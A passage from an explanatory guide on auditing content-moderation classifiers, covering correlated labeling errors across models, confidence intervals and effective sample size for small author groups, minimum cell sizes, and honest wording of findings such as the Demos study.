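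Their results also show why agreement between models can't replace hand labels. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than three such cases. Of the 26, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on unprotected targets, which the models labeled as hate speech even though HateCheck's definition excludes them. A researcher who checked one of these models against the other three would have missed these errors. The models' stated confidence wouldn't have helped much either, since MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors.

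Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. In a random sample of 1,000 harmless comments from the site with deaf users, those users would have written only about 20. If the original classifier flagged six of the 20, the estimated false positive rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. Labelling 400 harmless comments by deaf users would reduce the margin of error to about ±4.5 points, so researchers need to sample small groups more heavily.

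Even that margin is too narrow if a few people wrote most of the comments, because a classifier tends to make the same mistakes about the same person. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of comments, m is the number per author, and ρ measures how alike the errors are for comments by the same author, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 20 authors wrote 50 comments each and ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 comments give about as much information as 93 independent ones. At a false positive rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from ±1.9 points to ±6.1.

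Yee and colleagues' audit is a good model for this part of a report. Five annotators reviewed each tweet, and the paper gives 95% intervals and the number of tweets behind each word. They also disclose that Twitter changed the classifier partway through the audit. They summarise the differences between words with a standard deviation adjusted for the uncertainty in each word's result, which is meant to remove the variation that chance alone would produce. They also report the gap between the best and worst word, which still includes that variation.

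A minimum cell size is the smallest number of cases for which a study will publish a figure. It keeps people from being identified and keeps readers from trusting a figure based on too little data. The two purposes need different minimums. Ten authors may be enough to hide who wrote what, but they are too few for a useful error rate.

The rule has to cover the number of authors as well as the number of texts. Park Forest could have met any minimum number of comments and still have been ranked where it was because of two people. Statistical offices withhold a figure when one or two contributors account for most of it. They often have to withhold a second figure so that nobody can work out the first by subtraction.

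Releasing the underlying data can undo this protection. Hartmann and colleagues released their archive of Perspective scores with record identifiers but without the texts, and they acknowledge that people may still be able to use the identifiers to find the original texts.

Small-cell rules, which withhold figures based on too few cases, hide the groups whose results are most likely to be lost in a total. A study can reduce this problem by combining data from several months before it combines groups, because merging trans users into a broad LGBTQ category could conceal the problem that the breakdown was supposed to find. If a group is still too small, the table should include a note that there were too few cases to estimate, because readers may take a missing row to mean that there was no problem.

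Better wording would have helped Demos more than anything else on the list, since it requires no extra resources and would have made the weak points obvious. Demos could have reported that software labelled as aggressive about 213,000 tweets containing either of two insults, and that another program estimated from names and profiles that women wrote roughly half of them, instead of reporting that half of the offenders were women.
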